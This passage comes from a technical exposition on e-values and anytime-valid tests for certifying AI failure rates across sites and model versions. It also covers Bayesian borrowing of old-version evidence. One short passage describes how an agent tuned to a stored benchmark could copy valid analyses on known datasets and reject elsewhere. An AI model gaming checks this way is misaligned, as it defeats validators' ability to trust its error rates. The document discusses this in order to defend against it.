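The number is right for the runs that took place. Only 15% of them were at B, so their average failure rate was 0.0003. With a fixed common bet, the product remains valid for the average over the runs actually made, however the operator routes them, as long as each run's failure rate is defined as its rate given the earlier results. This holds because, on any record whose average rate is at or above the limit, the same inequality keeps the product at or below a running e-value with an expected value of 1. But it is wrong to quote the result for the original half-and-half traffic, where the rate is still 0.001. Rerouting may be a sensible safety measure, but the claim then holds only while the new routing stays in place. If site A closes for maintenance and B takes over its traffic, users face a failure rate of twice the limit.

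### What a regulator, an operator and a user would each need

A regulator who approves a system for use at all five sites needs the claim about every site, and should look at the smallest e-value. A regulator who licenses sites individually needs a list of named sites with a family-wise guarantee. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) observe in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* that regulators in medicine are used to family-wise control but have little experience with e-values. Switching to e-values may be a smaller change than it looks, because *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that closed testing with e-values can reject exactly the same hypotheses as closed testing with conditional error functions, an established method for trials whose design changes midway.

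For a regulator, the claim about "at least three of five" sites may justify a wider trial, because it shows that good performance was not limited to one site. It can't support a licence for any particular place.

An operator budgeting for compensation or repairs needs the average rate, weighted by traffic. The decision to suspend the fifth site requires that site's own record, which the average does not show. A list with a controlled false discovery rate may be enough for choosing which sites to inspect less often, since a wrong entry delays noticing a problem and later inspections can correct the error.

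Srivastava and Sah (2026) argue in *The AI Evaluability Gap* that an organisation should set its evidence threshold according to what is at stake, and do so before making the decision. They imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced the model through a randomised rollout and records when clinicians override it, while the other has only the accuracy figure. In their view, only the first hospital can defend its decision to use the model.

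A user at one site needs that site's own e-value. A patient whose local hospital is site 1 can rely on 36.7 without adjusting for the other four sites, provided that the choice of hospital did not depend on the results. If the patient chose site 1 from an advertisement for the site with the best record, the adjusted value of 18.3 applies instead. The product of 660 and the average of 29.3 offer no support to a patient at the fifth site, because both are large only as a result of runs at other hospitals.

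## Pooling sites in real time

The pass/fail e-value is an e-process, so a site's staff can stop testing whenever they like without making it invalid. A central office that watches all five sites may not be able to do the same, because it can base its decisions on results that the staff at any one site never see.

The difference is in the filtration, the record of what an observer knows at each moment. Site A's filtration contains only A's runs so far, while the office's contains every site's. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, call these the local and the global filtration. An e-process's guarantee covers only decisions based on a particular filtration, so a guarantee for the local filtration does not necessarily hold for the global one.

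A site's e-value can become invalid when another site's results reveal its future results. Suppose sites A and B run the same prompts in the same order, B is a week ahead, and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Each week brings 1,000 new prompts, each with a 0.001 chance of making the model fail, and A bets on θ1 = 0. When A finishes its first batch, the office already knows from B how A's second batch will turn out, and it lets A continue only if that batch will have no failures. If A's first batch had none, its e-value either stays at 2.72 or rises to 7.40, and it cannot fall to 0. Including the cases where the first batch has a failure, the e-value's expected value when the office stops is 1.63, well above the permitted maximum of 1.

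Wang and colleagues give a version with fair coins. A gambler starts with capital of 1, which grows by half on heads and shrinks by half on tails, and a second stream reveals each toss one step early. An observer who stops after the first toss unless the second will be heads ends with 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 or 0.5, which are equally likely and average 1.25. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) accordingly treats validity for decisions based on all streams as a stronger requirement than validity for decisions based on one stream alone. This stronger validity must also hold whatever is happening in the other streams.

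Testing one site at the threshold of 20 remains safe. Ville's inequality limits the probability that the site's e-process ever reaches 20, no matter when or why anybody stops. Merging is different because it relies on expected values. The table shows two sites that report twice.

| Probability under the null | Site A's e-value | Site B's e-value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 20, then 40 | 0, then 0 | 10, then 20 |
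| 2.5% | 20, then 0 | 20, then 0 | 20, then 0 |
| 2.5% | 0, then 0 | 20, then 40 | 10, then 20 |
| 92.5% | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

Each site's e-process is valid on its own record. It reaches 20 in 5% of cases, and from there it is equally likely to double or to drop to 0. The average has an expected value of 1 at each report. But an office that rejects the first time the average reaches 20 will do so in 7.5% of cases, because B's first report helps predict A's second.

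Lists of safe sites have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues note that if an office applies the e-BH procedure to local e-processes from K sites and stops on the global record, the false discovery rate can rise by a factor of up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. With five sites, a nominal rate of 5% could become 11.4%.

### When the joint record does no harm

If the sites are independent, the joint record adds no information about A's next run beyond what is in A's own past. The next factor therefore has the same expected value given either record, and Wang and colleagues prove that every local e-process is then also a global one. The office can average these e-processes at any time, because each has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the office stops.

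An analyst can also multiply the sites' e-values. Each new result changes one site's factor, and under the null hypothesis the product is never expected to increase. The results can therefore arrive in any order, as *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) points out for clinical trials in different hospitals.

An office that does not know how many of its sites are safe can split its capital between the average and the product. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) studied this for AI systems in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*. But their null is that the system works as intended on every stream, so a rejection raises an alarm. In simulations with 250 streams, when 75% of the streams departed from the null, the product typically rejected within 50 steps, sooner than the average did. When very few departed, the product had not rejected after 1,000 steps, while the average was among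 the fastest methods. Splitting the capital equally between the two came close to the better rule in both cases.

The same pattern appeared when they audited a medical image model on ten groups of images. The product was faster than the average when the model was biased on eight groups, and slower after they corrected the bias on all but one.

For a safety claim, the streams that depart from the null are the safe sites. With five clean sites and θ1 = 0, the half-and-half rule reaches 20 after 727 runs per site, compared with 599 for the product. If one site has an e-value of 0, the half-and-half rule takes 3,911 runs per site, compared with 3,218 for the average, and the product never reaches 20. The extra runs seem worthwhile to avoid having to guess whether the product or the average will work better, but the half-and-half rule contains a product, so it requires independent sites.

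Averaging can still be valid when results that arrive at the same time depend on each other. In the coin example, both e-processes are valid on the joint record if the second stream shows each toss as it happens instead of one step early. Wang and colleagues require only that the next results across all streams, taken together, depend on the past only through the current inputs. The office may even inspect the next inputs before deciding whether to stop. In a safety test, the null therefore has to hold for every kind of prompt. If it holds only on average over easy and hard prompts, an office could stop just before a hard batch.

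### Stopping on five zeros in a row

Choe and Ramdas (2026), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, measured how far a valid e-process can go wrong when an observer stops it on outside information. Their null is that a sequence of zeros and ones consists of independent draws with one unknown probability. They compared two e-processes for it:

- The first is a likelihood ratio that looks for dependence between neighbouring draws. It is valid for decisions based on the draws themselves.
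- The second, a conformal test martingale, converts each draw into a number that measures how unusual it is compared with earlier ones, and bets on those numbers. It is valid only for decisions based on the numbers, which do not reveal the draws.

Choe and Ramdas simulated sequences in which the null was true and each draw was a one with probability 0.3. They stopped both e-processes at the first run of five zeros, which an observer can see in the draws but not in the converted numbers. Over 10,000 repetitions, the likelihood ratio averaged 0.25 and the conformal process 1.39. The outside information here was the raw data. A central office would create the same fault by using other sites' results to decide when to stop.

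### Adjusting the running maximum

Their repair replaces the current value of the e-process with a function of its running maximum, the highest value it has reached so far. Write m for this maximum, which is at least 1 because the e-process starts there. The function they recommend is

A(m) = (m − 1 − ln m)/(ln m)², with A(1) = ½.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that the maximum ever reaches m is at most 1/m under the null. This bound applies to the whole path, so it holds whatever an observer knows. In the worst case the probability is exactly 1/m, so the maximum has density 1/m², and the expected value of an increasing function A of the maximum is the integral of A(m)/m² from 1 to infinity. A is an adjuster if this integral is at most 1. The adjusted e-process is therefore valid for decisions based on any larger record, and the office can average it with others. In the simulation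 with five zeros, adjustment lowered the conformal process's average from 1.39 to 0.60.

Applying an adjuster makes a threshold of 20 much harder to reach. The next table uses the bet θ1 = 0 and compares the recommended adjuster with a simpler one, √m − 1.

| Clean runs at the site | Local peak (m) | A(m) | √m − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.72 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 2,995 | 20 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| 4,603 | 100 | 4.45 | 9.00 |
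| 6,905 | 1,000 | 20.8 | 30.6 |
| 9,206 | 10,000 | 118 | 99.0 |

A site that would pass on its own after 2,995 clean runs needs about 6,850 before its adjusted value reaches 20. The simpler adjuster produces a larger value than the other at moderate peaks and a smaller one at very high peaks. The office has to choose between the two adjusters before seeing the data.

Choe and Ramdas also prove a converse. Any increasing function of the running maximum that works for every null, every e-process and every larger record must be an adjuster. The reason is that an observer who knew A's entire future could always stop A at its peak. For a system exactly at the limit with the bet θ1 = 0, the peak reaches each possible level m with probability 1/m, so an increasing function that wasn't an adjuster would have an expected value above 1. The proof does not cover functions that also use the current value,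 or methods that use the structure of a particular problem, so some deployments may have a repair that loses less evidence.

The office adjusts only the e-processes that need it, and one adjustment is enough however much extra information the office has. In the example where B runs A's prompts a week early, the office learns nothing new about B from A's results, so it can average B's unadjusted e-process with A's adjusted one.

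The running maximum also preserves evidence that a site would otherwise lose. In one simulation by Choe and Ramdas, the probability of drawing a one dropped from 0.5 to 0.2 for 100 draws and then returned to 0.5. The conformal process rose to about 10,000, while the average of the likelihood ratio and the adjusted conformal process reached only about 100. Once the probability returned to 0.5, the conformal process gradually lost its gains and fell below the average. Preserving old evidence can be a drawback for a safety claim, because a site that starts to fail keeps its old adjusted value.

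If the office only needs to decide whether to reject, it can use a Bonferroni correction instead of adjusters. The correction stays valid on the joint record, and the office rejects once any of the five sites reaches 100. With clean sites this takes 4,603 runs per site, far fewer than with the adjusted average. Adjusters are worth the extra runs mainly when the office needs an e-value that it can merge again later.

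### Averaging within each step

When sites report in steps, for example weekly, the office can instead take a weighted average of their factors each week and multiply these averages over time. Each factor must have an expected value of at most 1 given the past data from all sites. The weekly averages are then sequential e-values, and their running product is an e-process on the joint record. Each factor may come from a whole batch of runs, as *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* notes for sequential e-values in general. Results within a week may depend on each other in any way, and the office may use every site's past data to set the next bets and weights.

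Each factor must be valid given the pasts of all sites, not only its own. Suppose each site runs a batch of 1,000 prompts per step, and A's second batch repeats B's first. Each factor is valid given its own site's past, but B's first result reveals A's second. For a system at the limit, the product of the two steps' averages then has an expected value of 1.43. If A and B had run the shared prompts in the same step, the expected value would be 1.

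With averaging within steps, an operator doesn't accumulate evidence faster by having many clean sites. If five sites each make 100 clean runs a week with the bet θ1 = 0, every factor is 1.105, and so is their average. The product reaches 20 after 30 weeks, the same as with one site or fifty. If the sites were known to be independent, the office could multiply their factors within each week and reach 20 after six weeks.

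The design differs from an average of the sites' running e-values once failures occur. The next table compares the two after 30 weeks.

| Failures at the five sites | Weekly averages multiplied | Average of running e-values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| One | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Five at one site, in different weeks | 6.6 | 16.1 |
| One at each site, in different weeks | 6.6 | 0 |
| One at each site, in the same week | 0 | 0 |

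Multiplying weekly averages lets a site that failed one week start fresh the next, which helps if occasional failures are spread across all sites. Averaging the running e-values works better if one site is much worse than the rest, because that site can lower the average by no more than its own share.

### Late reports

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) considers human auditors who work through a queue, so results come back some time after they are requested. The delays slow the test, but its statistical guarantee still holds under two conditions. The delay must be independent of the result, given what was known at the time of the request, and any decision to stop must use only results that have come back.

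Failures often take longer to confirm than passes, because somebody has to investigate them. Suppose a site logs each pass at once but confirms a failure only after another 1,000 runs. With the bet θ1 = 0, an office that counts confirmed results would approve a system at the limit about 14% of the time instead of at most 5%. Comparisons between versions can go wrong similarly. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) points out that a treatment can change which outcomes have arrived by a given time. A release whose failures take longer to surface will look safer at first.

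The office can restore the 5% limit for a single site by taking runs in the order they started and waiting at the first unconfirmed one. The e-value then follows the same path as it would without delays, only later. But its value on a fixed date is still unsuitable for merging. If no failure is confirmed by the time the site has made 1,000 runs, the e-value always equals its value just before the first failure, and its expected value is 2. Counting every unconfirmed run as a failure is safe for merging too. But with θ1 = 0.0005, each unconfirmed run halves the e-value until it is confirmed as a pass, so having many outstanding results reduces the e-value sharply.

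Late reports can also make harmless dependence harmful. If A and B run the same prompts in the same week but A reports a week later, the office again knows A's results in advance. Wang and colleagues warn about such asynchronous experiments and suggest adjusters as a remedy.

Choe and Ramdas apply adjusters to forecasts whose outcomes arrive after a fixed delay. For forecasts made two days ahead, they keep one e-process for odd days and another for even days, so that each forecast's outcome is known before the next forecast in the same e-process. They then adjust both e-processes and average the results. This uses all the forecasts instead of only every second one.

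### Sites that join or leave

New sites can be added to a product of e-values easily, because a site that has just joined has an e-value of 1, which leaves the product unchanged. Ter Schure and Grünwald place no limit on the number of trials that can join. For example, ter Schure and colleagues report that the BCG vaccine collaboration's next update will cover ten trials instead of seven.

Adding a site to an average of e-values can push the average's expected value above 1, the most an e-value allows for a system at the limit. Suppose an office starts with one site and adds a second, at an e-value of 1, only if the first fails within 1,000 runs. Adding the second site raises the average from 0 to 0.5. Counting both the case where the first site fails and the case where it doesn't, the expected value for a system at the limit is 1.32. To avoid this, the office can reserve part of the weight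 for future sites from the start and count the reserve as 1 until they join. Five sites with weights of one sixth each and e-values of 2.72 would give an average of 2.43, and a sixth site could join at any time, at an e-value of 1, without changing it.

The office needs no reserve if it multiplies weekly averages. It can divide the weights among whichever sites will take part in the coming week, as long as it does so before that week's results exist.

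A site may leave at any time if its last e-value stays in the pool. Recalculating the pool without that e-value is not valid, whether the site leaves by accident or on purpose. For example, if four sites have e-values of 2.72 and the fifth has 0, removing the fifth raises the average from 2.18 to 2.72 and the product from 0 to 54.7.

A missed weekly report should count as a factor of 1 only if the site decided not to report that week before seeing any of the week's results. Suppose every site makes 100 runs a week and sends no report if any run fails. For a system at the limit, each weekly average then has an expected value of 1.095, which compounds to about 15 over 30 weeks. If the office can't tell why a report is missing, it can count the factor as 0, the lowest value the report could have produced.

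## Carrying evidence from one model version to the next

A site's record goes out of date when the developer replaces the model. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 (*Introducing Claude Opus 5*) and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*). Opus 5 was already the company's fourth model in two months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months*). A site that makes 50 runs a day needs 60 days to complete the 2,995 clean runs that bring its e-value to 20, so it would have enough evidence about one version just as the next arrived. Operators would therefore like to count the old version's runs towards a claim about the new one.

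### Why multiplying and discounting fail

The product of the versions' e-values tests only the global null, so a large product shows only that at least one version was below the limit, and that version may no longer be in use. Suppose an old version had no failures in 10,000 runs and the current one has had two in 1,000. With the bet θ1 = 0.0001, the old version's e-value is about 8,140 and the current version's is about 0.025. Their product is about 200, ten times the threshold, although the current version's observed failure rate is twice the limit.

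Giving old evidence less weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the old version was flawless and the bet is θ1 = 0. Its e-value after 10,000 runs would be about 22,000. If the operator averages the two versions' e-values with a weight of 0.1 on the old one, the old version contributes about 2,200, so the new version would pass even if it failed on every run. Preventing this would require a weight below 0.0009, and an even smaller one if the old record were longer.

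Averaging fails here because the old e-value isn't valid for the null hypothesis that the new version is at or above the limit. A valid e-value has an expected value of at most 1 under the null. This null doesn't restrict the old version, so the old e-value can have an expected value of 22,000.

Another way to discount the old evidence is to count each old run as a tenth of a run, which means raising the old e-value to the power 0.1. The 10,000 old runs then count as 1,000, and the new version needs only 1,995 clean runs of its own. A new version exactly at the limit would have 1,995 clean runs in a row 14% of the time, well above the intended 5%. If each old run counted as three tenths, the new version would pass without any runs of its own.

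No other discount can work without an assumption that links the two versions. A flawless old version always produces a clean record, so anything the operator calculates from a clean record and the new runs must be a valid e-value for the new runs alone. A clean old record therefore adds no evidence beyond what the new runs provide.

### Bounding how much worse the new version can be

The missing link can be a relative-rate bound, written ρ, which is an assumed upper limit on the ratio of the new failure rate to the old one. Write θold and θnew for the two rates. The derivation takes three steps:

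1. Assume that θnew ≤ ρ × θold.
2. Suppose the null is true, so that θnew ≥ θ0. Then θold ≥ θnew/ρ ≥ θ0/ρ.
3. Test the old data against the stricter limit θ0/ρ. If the null is true, the resulting e-value has an expected value of at most 1.

The new runs yield an e-value against θ0 as usual. It is valid given the old data, so the operator can multiply the two. With the bet θ1 = 0 and no failures in either record, the result is

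M = [1/(1 − θ0/ρ)]^(old runs) × [1/(1 − θ0)]^(new runs).

The table applies this to 10,000 old runs and 1,000 new ones, all without a failure.

| Assumed bound (ρ) | Limit for the old version | E-value from old runs | Combined e-value | New clean runs needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no worse) | 0.001 | about 22,000 | about 60,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 149 | 404 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 7.39 | 20.1 | 996 |
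| 10 | 0.0001 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1,995 |
| None | none | 1 | 2.72 | 2,995 |

A clean run of the old version provides about 1/ρ as much evidence as a clean run of the new one. With ρ = 2, the new version passes before its first run, so the claim rests entirely on the old record and the assumed bound. Suppose the bound is wrong, and the new version's failure rate is exactly at the limit while the old version's was a tenth of that. The old version then has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 clean runs, in which case the operator wrongly approves the new version.

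The bound must also hold for whichever version the developer releases. A good record may encourage a developer to make a more radical change next time, but the e-value stays valid provided the bound covers that change too.

Old evidence helps only if the old version's failure rate was below the limit by more than a factor of ρ. Suppose the old version failed three times in 10,000 runs, and the analyst always bets on half the limit being tested. The old e-value is 18.6 for ρ = 1 and 1.52 for ρ = 2. For ρ = 10 it is 0.21, so including the old record would weaken the case for the new version. The analyst has to decide whether to include the old record before seeing it.

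Bounds compound over several releases. If each version may be at most twice as bad as the one before, a version three releases back has to meet a limit of θ0/8. With 10,000 clean runs per version, the earlier versions count as 5,000, 2,500, 1,250 and so on clean runs of the current one, for a total of no more than about 10,000 however many there were. Even a bound of 1.2 per release grows to 6.2 after ten releases. The operator can avoid this growth by comparing every release with the same old version, if that version is still available.

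### What could justify a bound

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that an argument can have a hidden gap when a developer and a deployer both say "the model" but mean systems that may differ in their components, users or conditions. Reynolds argues that carrying a result across such a difference requires its own evidence. A general claim of improvement is not enough. For example, Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as much less likely than recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given, based on thousands of simulated scenarios. This is encouraging, but it gives no upper limit on how much more often Opus 5.5 might fail at one hospital's task than an earlier model.

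The most secure bounds come from changes that can only remove failures. If the developer keeps the model and adds a filter that hands some requests to a person, and a handover doesn't count as a failure, every run that fails with the filter would also have failed without it. The bound ρ = 1 then follows from the design. This argument doesn't hold if users respond to the filter by sending different requests.

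Old runs can still provide evidence about unchanged components if every failure has an identifiable source. Suppose each failure comes either from a document search that stays the same or from a model that is new. If the total failure rate is at least 0.001, at least one of the two must contribute 0.0005 or more. The 10,000 clean old runs give an e-value of 149 against the search contributing 0.0005 or more. Testing the new model separately takes 5,990 clean tests, twice as many as testing the whole system, so this approach saves work only if each separate test takes less than half as much work. It also assumes that the search performs as well with the new model as with the old one.

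### What it costs to test a bound

An operator could instead estimate the ratio by running both versions side by side, pairing each run of one with a run of the other and counting only the pairs in which exactly one version fails. If the new version fails at least twice as often as the old one, it accounts for at least two thirds of these failures. To test whether the ratio is below 2, an operator can bet that the versions are equally good, multiplying the e-value by 0.75 when the new version fails and by 1.5 when the old one does. If they are equally good, the e-value reaches 20 after about 51 such failures. When each version fails once in 10,000 runs, that takes about 254,000 runs of each. Showing only that the ratio is below 10 takes about 27,000 runs of each.

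Both figures are far above the 2,995 clean runs that would establish the original claim directly. Testing the ratio is practical when failures are common. At a failure rate of 1%, ruling out a doubling takes about 2,600 runs per version. A ratio tested on frequent, minor errors may not hold for rare, serious ones, because the serious errors could increase while the minor ones stay the same.

Paired regression tests, which give both versions the same inputs, can be more efficient. The new version's failure rate is at most the old version's rate plus the rate of new failures, where only the new version fails. Suppose long testing has shown that the old version's rate is at most 0.0008. Suppose also that the new version has nearly the same rate and fails only where the old one does. About 15,000 pairs without a new failure would show that the rate of new failures is below 0.0002, so the new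 version's failure rate is below the limit of 0.001. Testing the new version directly would take about 139,000 runs, because a rate of 0.0008 is hard to distinguish from 0.001.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reports a similar saving for AI agents that carry out statistical tests. With a limit of 0.0452 on the agent's error rate and a reference procedure at 0.040, an update that added no errors needed 1,414 simulated datasets when compared with the reference and 28,008 when tested from scratch. The saving disappears when the old version's error rate is far below the limit. If that rate is at most 0.0001, the paired test needs about 3,300 pairs, slightly more than the number of runs a direct test needs.

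The inputs have to be a fresh random sample of the site's traffic. Passing a regression suite that developers have used for years shows mainly that the new version handles those cases, which the developers may have fixed one by one.

### Staged rollouts

Software companies already compare versions in live use. Lindon, who works at Netflix, describes canary tests, in which a small random subset of devices receives an update before the rest. Engineers monitor measures such as loading time on both versions and abort the release if the new one performs worse. They use anytime-valid tests because the data arrive continuously and reacting late to a problem harms more users.

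A canary test checks whether an update is worse, so its null hypothesis is that nothing has deteriorated. Failing to reject that null doesn't establish a relative-rate bound, especially if the test was short. A new version with a failure rate at the limit of 0.001 has a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-run canary without a failure, even if that rate is ten times its predecessor's. To support a bound, the operator would have to reject the opposite null, that the ratio is at least ρ, which takes the large numbers of runs given above.

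Gathering the new version's own evidence during the rollout seems better. The operator could keep the new version on a small share of traffic until its own e-value reaches 20, while the old version handles the rest. A version exactly at the limit would cause about three failures on average during 2,995 runs, and the operator can stop after the first. This approach needs no assumption about the ratio, but it delays the full release and requires the old version to remain available.

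### When the bound may be wrong

A statistical test of the bound has its own probability of error. How the operator chooses ρ determines whether this adds to the total error probability.

If the operator fixes ρ in advance and computes an e-value against the hypothesis that the ratio exceeds ρ, the smaller of the two e-values is valid for the final claim, just as the smallest of the sites' e-values is valid for a claim about every site. If the new version is unsafe, either the ratio exceeds ρ or the old version was at or above θ0/ρ, and in either case the corresponding e-value has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. The smaller e-value therefore also has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, so the two error probabilities need not be added.

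The error probabilities do add up if the operator estimates the ratio ρ from the data. Suppose the upper confidence limit used for ρ is too low 2.5% of the time. To keep the total error probability at 5%, the combined e-value then needs a threshold of 40, which allows another 2.5%. With ρ = 2, the e-value of 404 would still pass easily.

The error rate of an engineering argument can't be measured. An assessor who thinks the argument has a 10% chance of being wrong can only say that the probability of a false approval is at most about 15%, and most of that figure comes from the assessor's judgement of the argument.

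### Six kinds of change to an AI analyst

Sun and colleagues ask which updates need new evidence. They study AI analysts, which are agents that run a statistical test and decide whether to reject a null hypothesis, for example that a generic drug is not equivalent to the original. The failure they study is rejecting a true null hypothesis. A developer, or the agent itself, may change the underlying model, the prompts or the decision rules at any time. Sun and colleagues divide these changes into six kinds.

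| Change | Example | Evidence owed before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot affect any decision | New report formatting | Proof that every decision uses identical code and inputs |
| Keeps the permitted paths and their calculations | New language model, edited prompt | None, if a rule that rejects whenever any path would reject has passed validation |
| Only replaces rejections with referrals to a person | Stricter referral rule | None |
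| Rejects only where a fixed reference analysis rejects | Extra check that can only veto | Proof from the design, and a known error bound for the reference |
| Chooses among validated analyses using independent information | Analysis set by the study's protocol | Validation of every analysis in the set |
| Anything else | New exclusion rule, new type of input | Tests on newly simulated data, with new scenarios for new inputs |

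The language model can be replaced without new evidence only when software restricts the model to choosing among fixed sequences of steps and fixed code makes every calculation that affects the decision. Under those conditions, even the worst possible choice of sequence can't raise the error rate above that of the rule that passed validation.

Most deployed assistants have no such restriction, because the model writes the answer that may be wrong. A new model for such an assistant therefore belongs in the last row. Sun and colleagues cite a hypothesis-testing agent whose error rate on one benchmark rose from 0.082 to 0.780 when its developers replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5. That is a 9.5-fold increase, so even a bound of ρ = 9 would have been wrong. The replacement was a smaller model, and an upgrade might behave differently, but two models from the same product family won't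 necessarily have a small ratio of error rates.

For changes in the last row, the validator freezes the new version, then simulates datasets in which the null is true. It deploys the version only if an upper confidence bound on its error rate is low enough in every scenario. The validator simulates new data each time because a developer who can see a stored benchmark can tune the agent to it. In an extreme case, an agent could copy a valid analysis on every stored dataset and reject the null on all others.

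Even with fresh data, repeated updates also raise the chance that an unsafe release eventually passes. If every release is unsafe and each has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes exceeds one half after 14 releases. Sun and colleagues instead divide a fixed lifetime error budget among the updates, giving the r-th attempt a share proportional to 1/r². Failed attempts use up their share too, since otherwise a developer could keep resubmitting until a release passed.

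The same schedule works for e-values. To limit the chance of ever approving an unsafe version to 5%, an operator would need a threshold of 32.9 for the first release and about 3,290 for the tenth. With the bet θ1 = 0, reaching these thresholds takes 3,492 and 8,095 clean runs, respectively. That is a lot of testing for versions that last two months, so an operator may reasonably settle for a 5% limit on each release, but should then say that the limit applies to each release separately.

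Sun and colleagues tested their method on a drug-equivalence agent and an agent that decides whether to launch new features in an online shop. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. Without validation, the agents' error rates reached 0.098 and 0.183, against a target of 0.05. With validation, the error rates stayed at or below 0.045 and 0.044, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the power that the best valid updates would have given.

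The guarantee covers only the scenarios the validator simulates. In the drug-equivalence example, 24 of 690 other scenarios had an estimated error rate above 0.05, though none was higher than 0.058. Simulation is also easier for a statistical test than for an assistant at a hospital, because the analyst can generate data for which the right decision is known.

### Bayesian borrowing

Bayesian statisticians have long used old data in new studies, particularly in clinical trials. They express their beliefs about the new failure rate as a prior distribution and update it with the new runs to get a posterior distribution. Old data can shape the prior without a fixed bound on the ratio.

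*A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) describes the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 ignores the old data, and a power of 1 gives them the same weight as new data. With a power of 0.2, 10,000 clean runs of the old version count as 2,000. If all failure rates were equally plausible before any runs, 1,000 clean runs of the new version would then bring the posterior probability that its failure rate is below the limit to 95.0%, compared with 63% without the old runs.

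The gain is real if the versions are similar, but the calculation has the same weakness as discounting an e-value. With a flawless old version, the new one needs only 994 clean runs to reach 95%, and a version exactly at the limit would complete that many clean runs 37% of the time. *Robust incorporation of historical information with known type I error rate inflation* (2022) makes the general point that a fixed prior favouring the desired conclusion leads to an ordinary test with a higher error rate. On this view, the operator could get the same result by ignoring the old data and accepting a 37% risk of a false approval.

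When a clinical trial borrows old data, its false-positive rate depends on how closely those data match the new data. *A Bayesian Hybrid Design with Borrowing from Historical Study* (2024) describes a trial that borrows data from earlier control patients, 30% of whom responded. The designers set the false-positive rate at about 10% for a current control response rate of 30%. If the current rate is 35%, the false-positive rate rises to as much as 23.8% with full borrowing. A dynamic method, which borrows less when the old and new data disagree, limits it to 16.0% if the designers also cap the permitted difference. But when the control response rates match, the dynamic method has 84% power, compared with 92.5% for full borrowing.

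Borrowing can also lower the false-positive rate. *Case Weighted Adaptive Power Priors for Hybrid Control Analyses with Time-to-Event Data* (2023) gives an example with 100 old and 100 new observations that have exactly the same mean. Any fixed weight between 0 and 1 keeps the false-positive rate below the nominal 2.5%, because the analysis treats the old observations as noisier than they are. A weight of 0.41 reduces the rate to 1.6%.

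Dynamic borrowing offers less protection when failures are rare. It relies on the new data to reveal a disagreement with the old data, but a new version whose failure rate is at the limit will often have no failures in 1,000 runs. If the old version also had none, the two records agree, and the method borrows heavily even though the new version is unsafe.

#### Learning from a series of releases

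A hierarchical model treats the failure rates of successive versions as draws from a common distribution and uses past versions to estimate how much the rates vary. Suppose each version is either flawless or has a failure rate exactly at the limit. The developer produces flawless versions with some unknown probability, and the assessor initially considers every value of that probability equally plausible. If long records show that the first five versions were flawless, the probability that the sixth is flawless is 6/7. Raising this to 95% then takes 1,153 clean runs of the sixth version, compared with 2,943 for an assessor who starts at even odds.

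The 95% is an average over the releases such a developer might produce. If the sixth release is at the limit, it still has a 32% chance of completing 1,153 clean runs. The statistical model assumes that the sixth release comes from the same process as the first five. That assumption is doubtful when the developer has changed the training method, and five releases are too few to check it.

#### Conservative Bayesian inference

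Safety engineers have developed a more cautious approach in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and then calculates the worst result consistent with them. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply it to cases where people believe the new software is better than the software it replaces. Salako, Strigini and Zhao, in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, extend it to other arguments from past experience, such as the claim that a system is "proven in use".

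For example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the new version's failure rate is at most 0.0001, because the old version achieved this and the new one should be no worse. The assessor says nothing else about the rate. The worst case puts the 90% at exactly 0.0001 and the remaining 10% at exactly 0.001, where an unsafe version is most likely to have a clean record. After n clean runs, the odds that the version is below the limit are at least

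9 × (0.9999/0.999)^n.

These odds reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95%, after 830 clean runs. Reaching the same odds takes 1,731 runs if the assessor's initial confidence in the improvement is 80%, and 3,270 if it is 50%. This confidence therefore matters as much as the tests, and the method makes that easy to see.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that this conservatism is "relative, not absolute". The worst case depends on the stated beliefs, the data, the statistical model and the claim, so a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. They also assume that runs fail independently at a constant rate, and cite earlier work finding that small departures from this assumption can change the results considerably.

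#### The dispute over error rates

The two sides disagree mainly about whether an error rate should hold even in cases the assessor considers unlikely. *Bayesian Design and Analysis of Precision Trials with Partial Borrowing* (2026) cites work on both sides. One cited title states that power gains from external information are "typically not possible" under strict control of the false-positive rate, while another proposes replacing that rate with Bayesian measures.

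A Bayesian can reply that strict control protects against a sharp decline between versions even when there is good reason to think one improbable, and that this protection requires thousands of runs. *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (2017) cites Grieve's argument that a small increase in the false-positive rate shouldn't rule out Bayesian methods. It also considers the ratio of a test's power to its false-positive rate as a measure of how much evidence a positive result provides. For a good version with a failure rate of 0.0001, this ratio is 14.8 for a test of 2,994 clean runs, but only 2.4 for the 994 clean runs that suffice with a power prior of 0.2, so most of the support for an approval based on 994 runs has to come from the old data.

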